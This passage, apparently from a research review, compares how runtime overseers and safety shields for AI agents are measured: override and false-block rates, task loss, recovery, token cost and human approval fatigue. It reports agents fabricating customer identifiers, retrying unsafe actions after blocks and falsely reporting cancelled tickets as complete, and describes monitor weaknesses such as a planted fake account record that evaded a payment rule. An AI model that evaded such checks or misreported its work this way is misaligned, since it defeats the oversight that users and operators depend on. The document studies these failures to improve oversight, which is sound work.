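where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. If the safest action has a 1% risk and δ is 0.5, the agent can take any action with a risk of up to 2%.

A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one allowed action, even when every option is dangerous. The threshold c/(c + h) would block all of them, leaving a car that is already skidding with no allowed action. But a relative threshold can be oddly strict in safe situations, because if one action has no risk, any δ above zero rules out every action with even a small risk. If the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues lower δ temporarily and restore it once progress resumes.

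In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, with 300 training games for each maze, the shield raised the share of games won in the smallest maze, which had one ghost, from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded, but the shield still raised its average score from −129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse, the agent completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The overrides improved performance in both settings, so there was no trade-off between capability and safety.

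The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues show that an agent can exceed a cap on the overall probability of an accident by taking several risks that the shield allows individually. They also prove that no shield can enforce such a cap without sometimes overriding an agent that would have stayed within it.

The proof uses only two rooms. A coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe action and a dangerous one that always causes an accident, and the cap on accidents is 50%. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms has an accident half the time, which is within the cap, while an agent that takes it in both always has an accident. In room 1, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in room 2. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, agents that take it in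 both exceed the cap. If it blocks the action in either room, it overrides an agent that was within the cap.

Under an absolute safety rule, a most permissive shield exists whenever a sound one does. Under a cap on risk, the designer has to decide where the agent may take the risk the cap allows. Heck and colleagues propose a shield that stays within the cap and permits as much as it can given the choices already made. There are usually many such shields, and each favours different agents.

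### Prices that made no difference

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) apply a weighted sum to language model agents. Their overseer checks an agent's plan before any of it runs, then allows it, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision. The loss for each plan is the sum of three penalties: one for allowing an unsafe plan, one for not allowing a safe plan, and one for the response itself. The response penalty is 0 for allowing a plan, 0.1 for revision, 0.3 for confirmation and 1 for a block.

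The overseer combines fixed rules with a learned risk score, and two thresholds determine how it uses the score. Hossain and colleagues looked for the best thresholds under 25 combinations of penalties, varying the penalty for allowing an unsafe plan from 1 to 20 and the penalty for not allowing a safe one from 0.1 to 5. The same pair of thresholds was best in every case.

This happened because moving the thresholds changed how the overseer responded to plans that the fixed rules had already caught, but never which plans it allowed. Whatever the risk score, the rules caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans in the test and stopped or questioned one of the 25 safe ones. Both error counts were therefore the same at every setting, so the weights on missed unsafe plans and interrupted safe ones added a constant amount to the loss and could not affect which setting was best.

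The result reflects the test set more than the overseer. Hossain and colleagues generated the plans from nine templates, and few seem to have been doubtful enough for the risk score to matter. They acknowledge that with more medium-risk plans, the best thresholds would depend on the weights given to lost capability and prevented harm. Those weights would be more informative on a harder set of 200 examples, written without reference to the rules, where the overseer blocked or questioned 16 of the 35 plans it should have allowed.

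The published optimum also doesn't seem to follow from the formula. On the original test, the risk score changed the response to 35 of the 128 plans from confirmation to a block, and a block was the labelled answer for all 35. Hossain and colleagues count this as an improvement. But their formula assigns a block a loss 0.7 higher than a confirmation, even when the block is correct, so the thresholds they selected raise the average loss by 0.19 while fitting the labels better.

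### A budget for the worst cases

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer that limits harm with one risk budget for the whole task. Before each step, the overseer samples several possible outcomes and scores the risk of each, using fixed rules and a language model's assessment. It averages only the worst outcomes, with the most weight on the very worst, and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the step would leave some of the budget unused, the overseer allows it and then deducts its actual risk score. If the step would use up the budget exactly, the overseer allows it and then stops the task. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent has to try something else, and after a few failed attempts the overseer ends the task with a safe response.

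Suppose one action always has a cost of 1, and a second has a cost of 0 in 98 samples out of 100 and 40 in the other two. The average cost is 1 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. The average over the five worst samples is 1 for the first and 16 for the second. With 10 left in the budget, the overseer would reject the second action, even though its average cost is lower.

On attacks that add malicious instructions to the user's prompt, the full system cut the success rate against agents based on Llama 3 70B from 87.75% to 43.5%. A version that used the ordinary average cut it only to 69.75% and completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. The evidence is less clear for GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 55.5% of the time with no defence, 40.35% with the full system, and 71.75% with the ordinary-average version. A less sensitive risk measure alone should not make an overseer worse than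 having none. These tests also count every successful attack equally, so they don't show whether the budget prevents the most damaging ones.

As expected, Pan and colleagues found that a larger budget let agents complete more tasks but also let more attacks succeed. They recommend a budget of about 20, but this is in units of their own risk score, so another company cannot tell from it how much harm it would be accepting.

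### A budget for false alarms

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, limit the lost capability instead. Their overseer halts programming agents that look likely to fail, and the designer chooses how often it may halt a run that would have succeeded. The overseer learns a rule from past runs, built from conditions such as repeated failed actions and tool errors, and checks that rule at every step.

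The overseer accumulates evidence like a gambler betting that the run will fail. The evidence starts at 1. Let *X* be 1 if the rule fires at a given step and 0 if not. The overseer multiplies the evidence by

exp(*sX*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*s*)),

where *s* sets the size of the bet and *p*₀ is a reference rate. If the rule fires with probability *p*₀, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler breaks even. If a successful run never has a higher chance than that of triggering the rule, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

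Chen and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the overseer stops a run when the evidence reaches 100. With their values of *p*₀ = 0.78 and *s* = 0.328, the evidence grows by 6.5% when the rule fires and shrinks by 23% when it doesn't. Even if the rule fires at every step, the overseer needs 73 steps to stop a run.

The guaranteed limit on false alarms is higher than 1%. The designers also allow for up to 10% of successful runs in this experiment triggering the rule unusually often, which raises the limit to 11% even if they know the reference rate exactly. Learning the rule from a limited number of runs raises it further.

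The method was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, with an agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. The overseer learned from 180 runs and was evaluated on the other 120.

| | Without the overseer | With the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that continued to the end | 98 | 69 |
| Successful runs that continued to the end | 22 | 19 |
| Share of completed runs that succeeded | 18.33% | 21.59% |
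| Tokens used, compared with no overseer | 100% | 65.54% |

The overseer stopped 3 of the 22 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%, so the test can't show whether the overseer's true false-positive rate is within its limit.

With the overseer, the success rate among completed runs rose, but the agent solved three fewer problems. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the saved tokens are worth. The overseer saved the tokens of about 41 average runs, or nearly 14 for each lost solution. The agent used the tokens of about 5.5 average runs per solved problem without the overseer and about 4.1 with it. A company with a long queue of similar problems would therefore solve more of them with the same number of tokens, but one that needed answers to these particular 120 problems would have three fewer.

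### Harm that cannot be undone

Converting harm into minutes seems to assume that enough saved time can make up for the harm. That is reasonable if the harm is an hour of repeated work, but less so if it is the loss of a hospital's only copy of its records.

Defenders of a weighted sum can reply that giving harm a very large weight already makes an overseer very cautious. If a false block counts as 2 minutes lost and a loss of records counts as 10,000, the threshold for blocking is a 0.02% chance of harm. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 15,000 trials without harm to show that a type of action is below this threshold, and until then the overseer would have good reason to block it. A block also lets the company approve a deletion later, whereas it cannot reverse one that has already happened. If a block only delays an action, a false block may lose little.

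A strict ranking gives irreversible harm more weight, but it needs a minimum probability below which the overseer ignores the risk, or the overseer will block everything. Choosing that minimum again means deciding how much safety is worth. The most practical compromise is probably to cap irreversible harm and weigh other harms against lost capability. Someone then has to classify the harms, and the classification can change over time, since a deletion may be reversible only until the backup expires.

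### When a few harms do most of the damage

In the comparison of A and B, all ten harms were assumed to be equally bad. Suppose instead that nine of them waste 10 minutes each and the tenth destroys a week's work, or 2,400 minutes. If A misses only the tenth, it saves 90 minutes and loses 200 to overrides. If the four harms B prevents include the tenth, it saves 2,430 minutes and loses 60. B is now far better, even though it misses six harms and A misses only one.

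A weighted sum can handle this if *h* varies from action to action, but *h* is hard to estimate. Suppose one harm in 10,000 does 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. These rare harms then account for about half of all the damage, but a sample of 1,000 harms has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The average damage per harm in the sample will usually be about half the true average, and an overseer who relies on it will be too lenient.

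One response is to focus on the worst outcomes, as Pan and colleagues do. This makes sense for a company that could survive many small losses but not an enormous one, but it still requires data. If a disaster follows an action 1% of the time, a sample of 20 outcomes has only an 18% chance of including one. When the sample doesn't include one, the average of the worst outcomes looks as harmless as the ordinary average. Engineers may do better to estimate the damage directly from what the action can reach, for example by checking how many records a command could delete.

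### When different people pay

In medicine, the same patient usually faces both the risk of unnecessary treatment and the risk of an untreated disease, so the patient can decide how to weigh them. With an overseer, an employee may lose the 2 minutes while a customer suffers the harm. If employees can adjust the threshold, they have a reason to set it too high.

In one traffic-light experiment, Pranger and colleagues designed a shield to reduce waiting times for buses. It did, but other traffic waited longer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people are on the buses and how their time is weighed against that of people in other vehicles, and the shield's cost function included neither.

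A weighted sum can give each group its own weight, which at least puts the judgement in writing, but the total can still hide a very uneven result. A's 200 lost minutes could be 2 minutes each for 100 people, or more than three hours for one person whose work resembles an attack. Setting a separate limit on each group's losses prevents this but makes the total higher. Reporting each group's losses separately leaves the choice open, although the frontier then has a dimension for every group and quickly becomes hard to compute or read.

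## Applying the measures to language model agents

Researchers developed most of the formal measures for machines such as water tanks, factories and drones. A language model agent works through text and may have a fixed set of tools, such as "look up order" and "issue refund", or a shell, which lets it run almost any command on a computer. The measures apply to such an agent only as far as their assumptions hold. Between them, they assume a complete rule, a model of what each action will do, a known set of actions or a distance between actions, and an agent that reacts to a block in a predictable way.

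### Four assumptions

An airline's rules for its customer service agent are usually several pages of prose, and someone has to turn them into conditions that a program can check. Language models do this badly. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules for their customer service overseer, then corrected them by hand, ending up with 45 rules for 43 tools. Even correct rules for tools miss harm that an agent does with words alone, such as recommending a drug that a patient is allergic to. In customer service and travel tests, attacks that relied on the agent's replies succeeded 41.0% of the time without the overseer and 30.2% with it.

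It is even harder to model an action's consequences. A shell command can run a program that the agent has just written, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. An overseer can make an informed guess, as Claude Code's classifier does, or block whatever it cannot model. Sankar and colleagues chose to block, and in their tests with attackers, 13% of the blocked calls used tools, such as a general shell, whose effects the overseer could not determine.

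Distance between commands is the weakest of the four assumptions. The commands `rm -r ./cache` and `rm -r /cache` differ by one character, but the first deletes a folder in the current project and the second deletes one at the top level of the disk. A short Python program could do exactly what the first command does and look nothing like it. Comparing effects instead of text would require a model that predicts each command's effects, and someone would still have to choose how to measure the distance between those effects.

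The last assumption concerns what happens after a block. The theorem by Oh and colleagues, for example, applies to agents that learn with the filter in place. A language model agent is usually trained without its overseer, and the database tests by Zheng and colleagues showed that its next step depends on how the refusal is worded. With the least informative notice, agents made unsafe retries after about half of blocks. Adding the record's true current state cut this to 26.6%, and also explaining that a precondition had failed cut it to 5.2%. The rate also varied by model. With the least informative notice, Llama 3.2 3B retried after 96.5% of blocks and Phi-4-mini after 21.8%. Identical verdicts can therefore lead to very different task losses, depending on the wording of the notice and the model.

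Some evidence suggests that agents rarely swap one unsafe tool call for another. In *RAIL Guard*, agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call. With only 31 cases, the true rate of switching could be as high as 9%.

### Which measures carry over

| Measure | What it needs | Agent with a few well-defined tools | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
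| Override rate | A log of proposed and executed actions | Works | Works, but one command can contain many actions |
| False-block rate | Labels for harmful and harmless actions | Works | Works, but labelling is harder |
| Task loss | Runs with and without the overseer | Works | Works |
| Transparency | A rule that a program can check on any history | Works for rules about recorded facts | Rarely works |
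| Permissiveness | A list of possible actions | Works | Has little meaning |
| Deviation | A distance between actions | Works for amounts and dates | Has no natural definition |

The override rate can be calculated from a log alone, but the choice of what to count as one action matters even more than it does for cars. An agent that deletes ten files with ten tool calls gives the overseer ten chances to intervene, while one that deletes them with a script gives it only one. The overseer in *NEXUS* judges whole plans and the one in *Learn then Bet* ends whole runs, so neither's override rate is comparable with that of an overseer that blocks single calls.

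False-block rates require labels, which are easiest to get when a program can check the outcome, as it could for Zheng and colleagues' database guards. Task loss is easier to measure for language model agents than for self-driving cars because researchers can copy a simulated shop and run the same task twice, though the two runs may still differ by chance. When Sankar and colleagues added explanations to their overseer's refusals, their largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The model solved 43 tasks only without explanations, but in 35 of them the overseer refused nothing during the run with explanations, so the explanations cannot have caused those 35 failures.

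Transparency makes sense when every action is a call to a known tool. Sankar and colleagues' overseer passes on every call its rules allow without changing it, so it is transparent with respect to those rules. Its transparency depends on the accuracy of the records it reads. Some calls require the customer's confirmation, and in the tests a language model judged from the conversation whether the customer had confirmed. If the model judged wrongly, the overseer could block a call that the customer had approved.

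Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, apply something close to permissiveness. A company may allow its agent to read, export, create and delete records. If a user asks only for a summary of recent records, their system leaves the agent only the tool for reading during that request. The system can shorten the company's list of allowed tools but never add to it, so the agent cannot exceed its standing permissions even if the system misreads the request. It is less certain that the shorter list will suit the request, because that depends on reading the request correctly and on accurate descriptions of what each tool can do. In 306 trials, no unsafe action took place, but the system accepted unsafe proposals as drafts at rates between 9% and 27%. A stricter version stopped this but completed far fewer tasks.

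These comparisons are no longer meaningful once the list of tools includes a shell. Removing the export tool doesn't reduce what an agent can do if it can export the same records with a shell command.

Deviation can still be measured for some arguments within a call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the nearest allowed amount is 40. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that looks for such corrections and proves that the rules allow them. They ran it on 1,613 refusals after the experiment ended. Only 252 of these resulted from the values in the call, and the search found an allowed correction for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The other refusals needed an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all, so there was no nearby call to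 substitute.

### Safe and unsafe success

Some agents complete a task by breaking the rules, so an overall success rate can hide what an overseer achieves. Researchers therefore divide it into two parts:

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate.

Safe success is the share of all episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without breaking a rule. Unsafe success is the share in which it reaches the goal but breaks a rule on the way.

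*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) uses this division and is the source of the figures that Dantas and colleagues report. The study ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. It ran each of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times for every combination of model and design. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which have about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters.

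In the first design, the agent's calls took effect without a check. In the second, Triad, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against general principles. The third, Triad-Safety, also gave the verifier the airline's or shop's rules. After a rejection, the agent saw the verifier's criticism and tried again. After a third rejection in the same turn, the action went through anyway, so the overseer was not sound.

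Each cell below gives the results for the three designs in that order.

| Model and domain | Success (%) | Safe success (%) | Tokens per episode (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 25.3 / 23.3 | 0.0 / 0.7 / 0.0 | 32.5 / 86.3 / 90.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 20.0 / 21.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 | 32.1 / 82.0 / 83.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 26.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 5.3 / 4.7 | 58.3 / 130.2 / 128.7 |
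| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 5.5 / 5.5 | 2.6 / 4.4 / 2.9 | 52.9 / 114.3 / 107.7 |

Checking changed overall success by at most 3.4 percentage points, so the overseers caused almost no task loss. But checking increased the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Safe success never rose above 5.3%, and the overseers improved it very little except with GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks.

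Most violations involved made-up identifiers. In one retail episode, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. An audit found identifiers without a proper source in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the study's best-known result, that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals. The 94% also comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Yet Sah and colleagues list only 157 interventions in the 345 retail episodes where that model's verifier had the rules. The interception rate must therefore cover a narrower set of violations than the audit. They acknowledge that a verifier that reads only text has trouble determining where an identifier came from. Their remedy is a program that rejects any identifier that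 did not appear in an earlier tool result.

The rule about third rejections had little effect on the results. Only 28 episodes reached it, and just one succeeded. In all 28, the verifier gave the same reason each time, which suggests that the agents were stuck and more attempts would not have helped.

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents fail because they cannot find a permitted alternative after a block. This may be true of small models, but results from models with 9 and 20 billion parameters provide little evidence about the most capable ones. Dantas and colleagues also stress that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

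### Recovery rate

Recovery rate is the share of overridden episodes in which the agent still completes its task. Override counts don't distinguish a block that leads to a quick correction from one that ends the work, which is far more disruptive. Sah and colleagues report recovery rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to almost zero on some retail tasks. After rejections on safety grounds, that model recovered in 8 of 25 airline cases and none of 3 retail cases.

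These rates look dismal until we compare them with episodes in which nothing went wrong.

| What happened in the episode | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Agents that the verifier rejected succeeded almost as often as agents that met no obstacle. Tool errors, such as a badly formed call, were associated with a larger drop in success. The comparison was not controlled, since harder tasks may cause more rejections, but it suggests that recovery was low mainly because these agents rarely succeeded even without an obstacle. A recovery rate therefore needs to be compared with the success rate on similar tasks without a block.

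Measuring the cost of overriding a language model agent also requires a clear definition of recovery. Sankar and colleagues count a refused action as recovered if the agent later meets the missing requirement and carries the action out. Agents recovered from 34 of 620 refusals (5.5%) when the overseer gave no reason, and from 48 of 526 (9.1%) when it gave one. This definition excludes some correct responses to a refusal. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the airline never refunds, and the overseer blocks the cancellation. If the agent then explains the policy and offers a permitted alternative, it has reached the correct result. A definition based on correct results would count this as a recovery, but Sankar and colleagues' definition does not. Of the 1,702 calls that the overseer stopped, 313 broke an outright prohibition, so no later step could have made them acceptable.

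*AURA-Eval* (2026) separates tasks with a safe route from tasks without one. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases with a safe route and in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases without one. If, for example, 40% of blocked tasks have no safe route, even a perfect agent can complete only 60% of them safely. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether an agent failed to find a safe route or correctly stopped because none existed.

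A high recovery rate is not always a good sign, because an overseer can raise it by adding needless blocks that agents easily get around, such as rejecting a harmless call for its wording.

### Checks that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a few simple checks can make an agent more successful. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. An agent can therefore cancel a ticket that is not eligible for cancellation, receive no error and report that the task is complete. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

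Each of the four added gates is a short program that uses no second language model and reads the database before a change takes effect. The gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it. If a gate rejects a call, the database stays unchanged and the agent receives the reason.

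| Agent and test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for GPT-4o mini is well established for these tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2 points in the first test and a nearly identical result in the second. The model also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker, because its interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the test.

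The improvement appeared mostly on tasks where the gates intervened. For GPT-4o mini, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while no configuration without them solved it more than once in 16.

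Reddy and colleagues also compared the changes each gate blocked with the reference solutions. They counted a block as false if the reference solution included the change. The comparison covered a fifth gate, which they left out of the final four.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
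| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Of the five gates, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger gate raised the rate, even though all nine of that gate's rejections were correct. That difference may be noise, but a correct rejection doesn't necessarily help the agent finish the task. In one task, the gates repeatedly rejected the agent's actions, and it failed all five times without finding another plan.

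The gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and an error in a gate explained much of it. In a separate test of tool use, a gate that checked for nonexistent tools never fired in 200 tasks. The gain also depended on which tasks were chosen. On eight airline tasks selected for their many silent violations, it was 30 points, more than double the gain on the full set.

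It is not entirely clear why the gates worked. Reddy and colleagues wrote them from the policy and tested them on tasks governed by the same policy, without holding back a separate set of tasks. They also did not test whether reminding the agent of the same rules would have worked as well. Part of the benefit may come from the reasons given in the refusals.

The results do not contradict those of Sah and colleagues, because the violations were different. An illegal cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task fails even if nobody notices the violation. Blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task correctly. An agent that invents an identity can still leave the database in the right state, so blocking it can only put a success at risk. The checks also differed in quality. A gate reads the facts from the database, while the verifier in the earlier study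 was the same small model that had made the mistake.

Sankar and colleagues' results fall between the two. Across airline, retail and telephone company tasks, the success rate was 72.7% without their overseer, 68.9% when it refused without explanation and 70.9% when it explained its refusals. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% is not significant.

### False alarms on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In some runs, attackers hide instructions in the emails or web pages the agent reads. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or setting.

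The rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In banking, 79.2% of harmless runs set off an alarm, compared with 11.1% in travel, because moving money is a normal part of a banking agent's job.

Much of the problem comes from the benchmark. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and has no opportunity to approve anything after that, so a rule that forbids payments without approval blocks every payment. In τ-bench, by contrast, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of recorded runs. The same rules would probably raise fewer false alarms there, although Kekatos and colleagues did not measure this.

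The 29.3% figure is the share of harmless runs in which an overseer would have intervened at least once. It does not measure how many tasks would have been lost, because no agent had the chance to respond, and some might have asked for approval and finished the task.

Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags only payments to recipients missing from the account's records. On banking tasks, alarms in harmless runs fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But an attacker could defeat the new rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which removed the flag from 94% of the flagged payments. Accepting only records returned by the agent's own lookups stopped this attack without changing detection or false alarms.

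### What defences cost in completed tasks

Other researchers have measured task loss directly by running agents on AgentDojo with a defence in place, and their results range from a heavy loss to none. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's original tests included an attack detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. In *CT0* (2026), a guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent completed 13 of 32 harmless tasks instead of 23.

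*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a strict gate on several kinds of task. On office tasks, the gate cut the success rate from 26.4% to 16.3% with no measured gain in protection, because no attack succeeded with or without it. On banking tasks, the gate acted on 91% of calls, but task success hardly changed, from 38.2% to 37.5%, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 8.3% to zero. The override rate would have been a very poor guide to task loss here.

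A guard that doesn't lower an agent's task performance on one benchmark can lower it substantially on another. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent's task score rose slightly, from 89.7% to 90.7%. The same guard lowered the task score on AgentDyn from 73.3% to 66.7% and task completion on AgentHarm from 70.9% to 52.8%.

Tests of more capable models also show a cost, which depends on the type of overseer. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two guards with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Simulated customers tried to talk the agent into breaking a shop's policy. One guard used fixed checks on the database and earlier tool results, and the other was a language model that read the policy and the whole conversation.

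For each attack, the researchers also gave the agent related harmless tasks. The agent's paired score for an attack is the share of those harmless tasks it completes if it safely refuses the attack, and zero otherwise. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero. Dividing the average paired score by the rate of safe refusals gives the average share of related harmless tasks completed, counting only the attacks the agent safely refused.

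| Model | No guard | Fixed checks | Language model guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91% | 95% | 82% |

The language model guard lowered this share by 8 or 9 points for all three models, while the fixed checks did not lower it for any. The guards were about equally good at stopping attacks. With Claude Opus 4.8, safe refusals rose from 71.1% to 72.6% with fixed checks and to 74.7% with the language model. These results support Reddy and colleagues' case for simple gates, and they come from much stronger agents. But the evidence is narrower than the number of episodes suggests, because all the attacks are variations on 17 scenarios in one simulated shop.

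The rule can matter more than the model or the method of checking. In a separate set of tests, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents to read records but not change them. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, but on telephone company tasks, which rarely required changes, it stayed at about 75%. Most of the lost work was therefore due to the ban on changes, and a more accurate overseer enforcing the same ban would have lost that work too.

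### Added tokens and delay

An overseer uses computing time even when it blocks nothing. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures this with a latency ratio, the average time per episode with the guard divided by the average time without it. A ratio of 1.5 means episodes take 50% longer on average with the guard. Override rates don't include this extra time, and neither does task loss unless the reward depends on time.

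The delay depends greatly on the type of check. The database guards that Zheng and colleagues tested typically took less than a millisecond. Three language model guards in *StepGuard* added between 0.60 and 0.92 seconds per call and used roughly 200 to 250 tokens per check. At 0.92 seconds per call, a task with 100 calls would take about a minute and a half longer.

Sah and colleagues found that token use grew faster than the number of calls to the model, which rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Each call includes the conversation so far, and every plan and criticism lengthens it. Some episodes also used far more tokens than average. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the Triad design used 130,000 tokens on average, but one episode in twenty used at least 355,000. Not all of the increase is due to oversight, since the checked designs also added a planning step to the basic agent.

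Some defences use fewer tokens than an unprotected agent. *CapLite* (2026) compared several on small models under attack.

| Defence | Tokens per episode (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| CapLite | 17.1 |
| DRIFT | 28.1 |
| IPIGuard | 60.5 |
| Progent | 63.4 |
| CaMeL | 93.7 |

An agent that gives up early uses few tokens, so low token use is not always an advantage. With CapLite, agents completed about 29% of their tasks under attack and no attack succeeded. With Progent, they completed 40.6%, but 676 attacks succeeded.

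Dividing tokens by completed tasks avoids rewarding agents that give up, but the result depends on whether unsafe successes count. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the unchecked agent used about 200,000 tokens per success and the Triad agent about 500,000. Per safe success, the unchecked agent used about 8.7 million tokens and the Triad agent about 2.4 million. The second comparison is rough because it rests on one safe success in 150 episodes without checks and eight with them.

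## The cost of asking people to approve actions

When a language model checks an agent's actions, each check uses tokens and time, but later checks need not be any worse than the first. A person who checks actions also uses up attention, so a needless request for approval may make them less likely to notice a dangerous action later.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when a drug they are about to prescribe could interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor can change the prescription or dismiss the warning. Medical papers call a dismissal an "override", so in hospitals the person overrides the software.

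*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which doctors dismissed between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

A high dismissal rate does not by itself show fatigue, because many dismissals are right. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. The rate also includes alerts that doctors dismiss while following the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital dismissed 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. For 60% of the dismissals, doctors gave the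 reason that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. Those alerts worked if the doctors meant it, though some may have picked the quickest answer on the list.

Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate dismissals of alerts to more adverse drug effects. Poly and colleagues attribute excessive dismissals partly to false alarms and partly to messages that don't explain why the alert appeared.

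Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether fatigue comes from getting too much information at once or from gradually getting used to an alert. The data came from 112 clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. These results fit information overload better than gradual loss of attention to a familiar alert.

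An extra reminder may also reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician accepts a lone reminder with probability *a*, and each additional reminder lowers the probability of accepting each one by 30%. Then *n* reminders lead to *na* × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ acceptances on average, which is 1.40*a* for two reminders, 1.47*a* for three and 1.37*a* for four. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. But the study compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders experimentally, so the true effect of adding one could be smaller.

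### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual commands out of habit.

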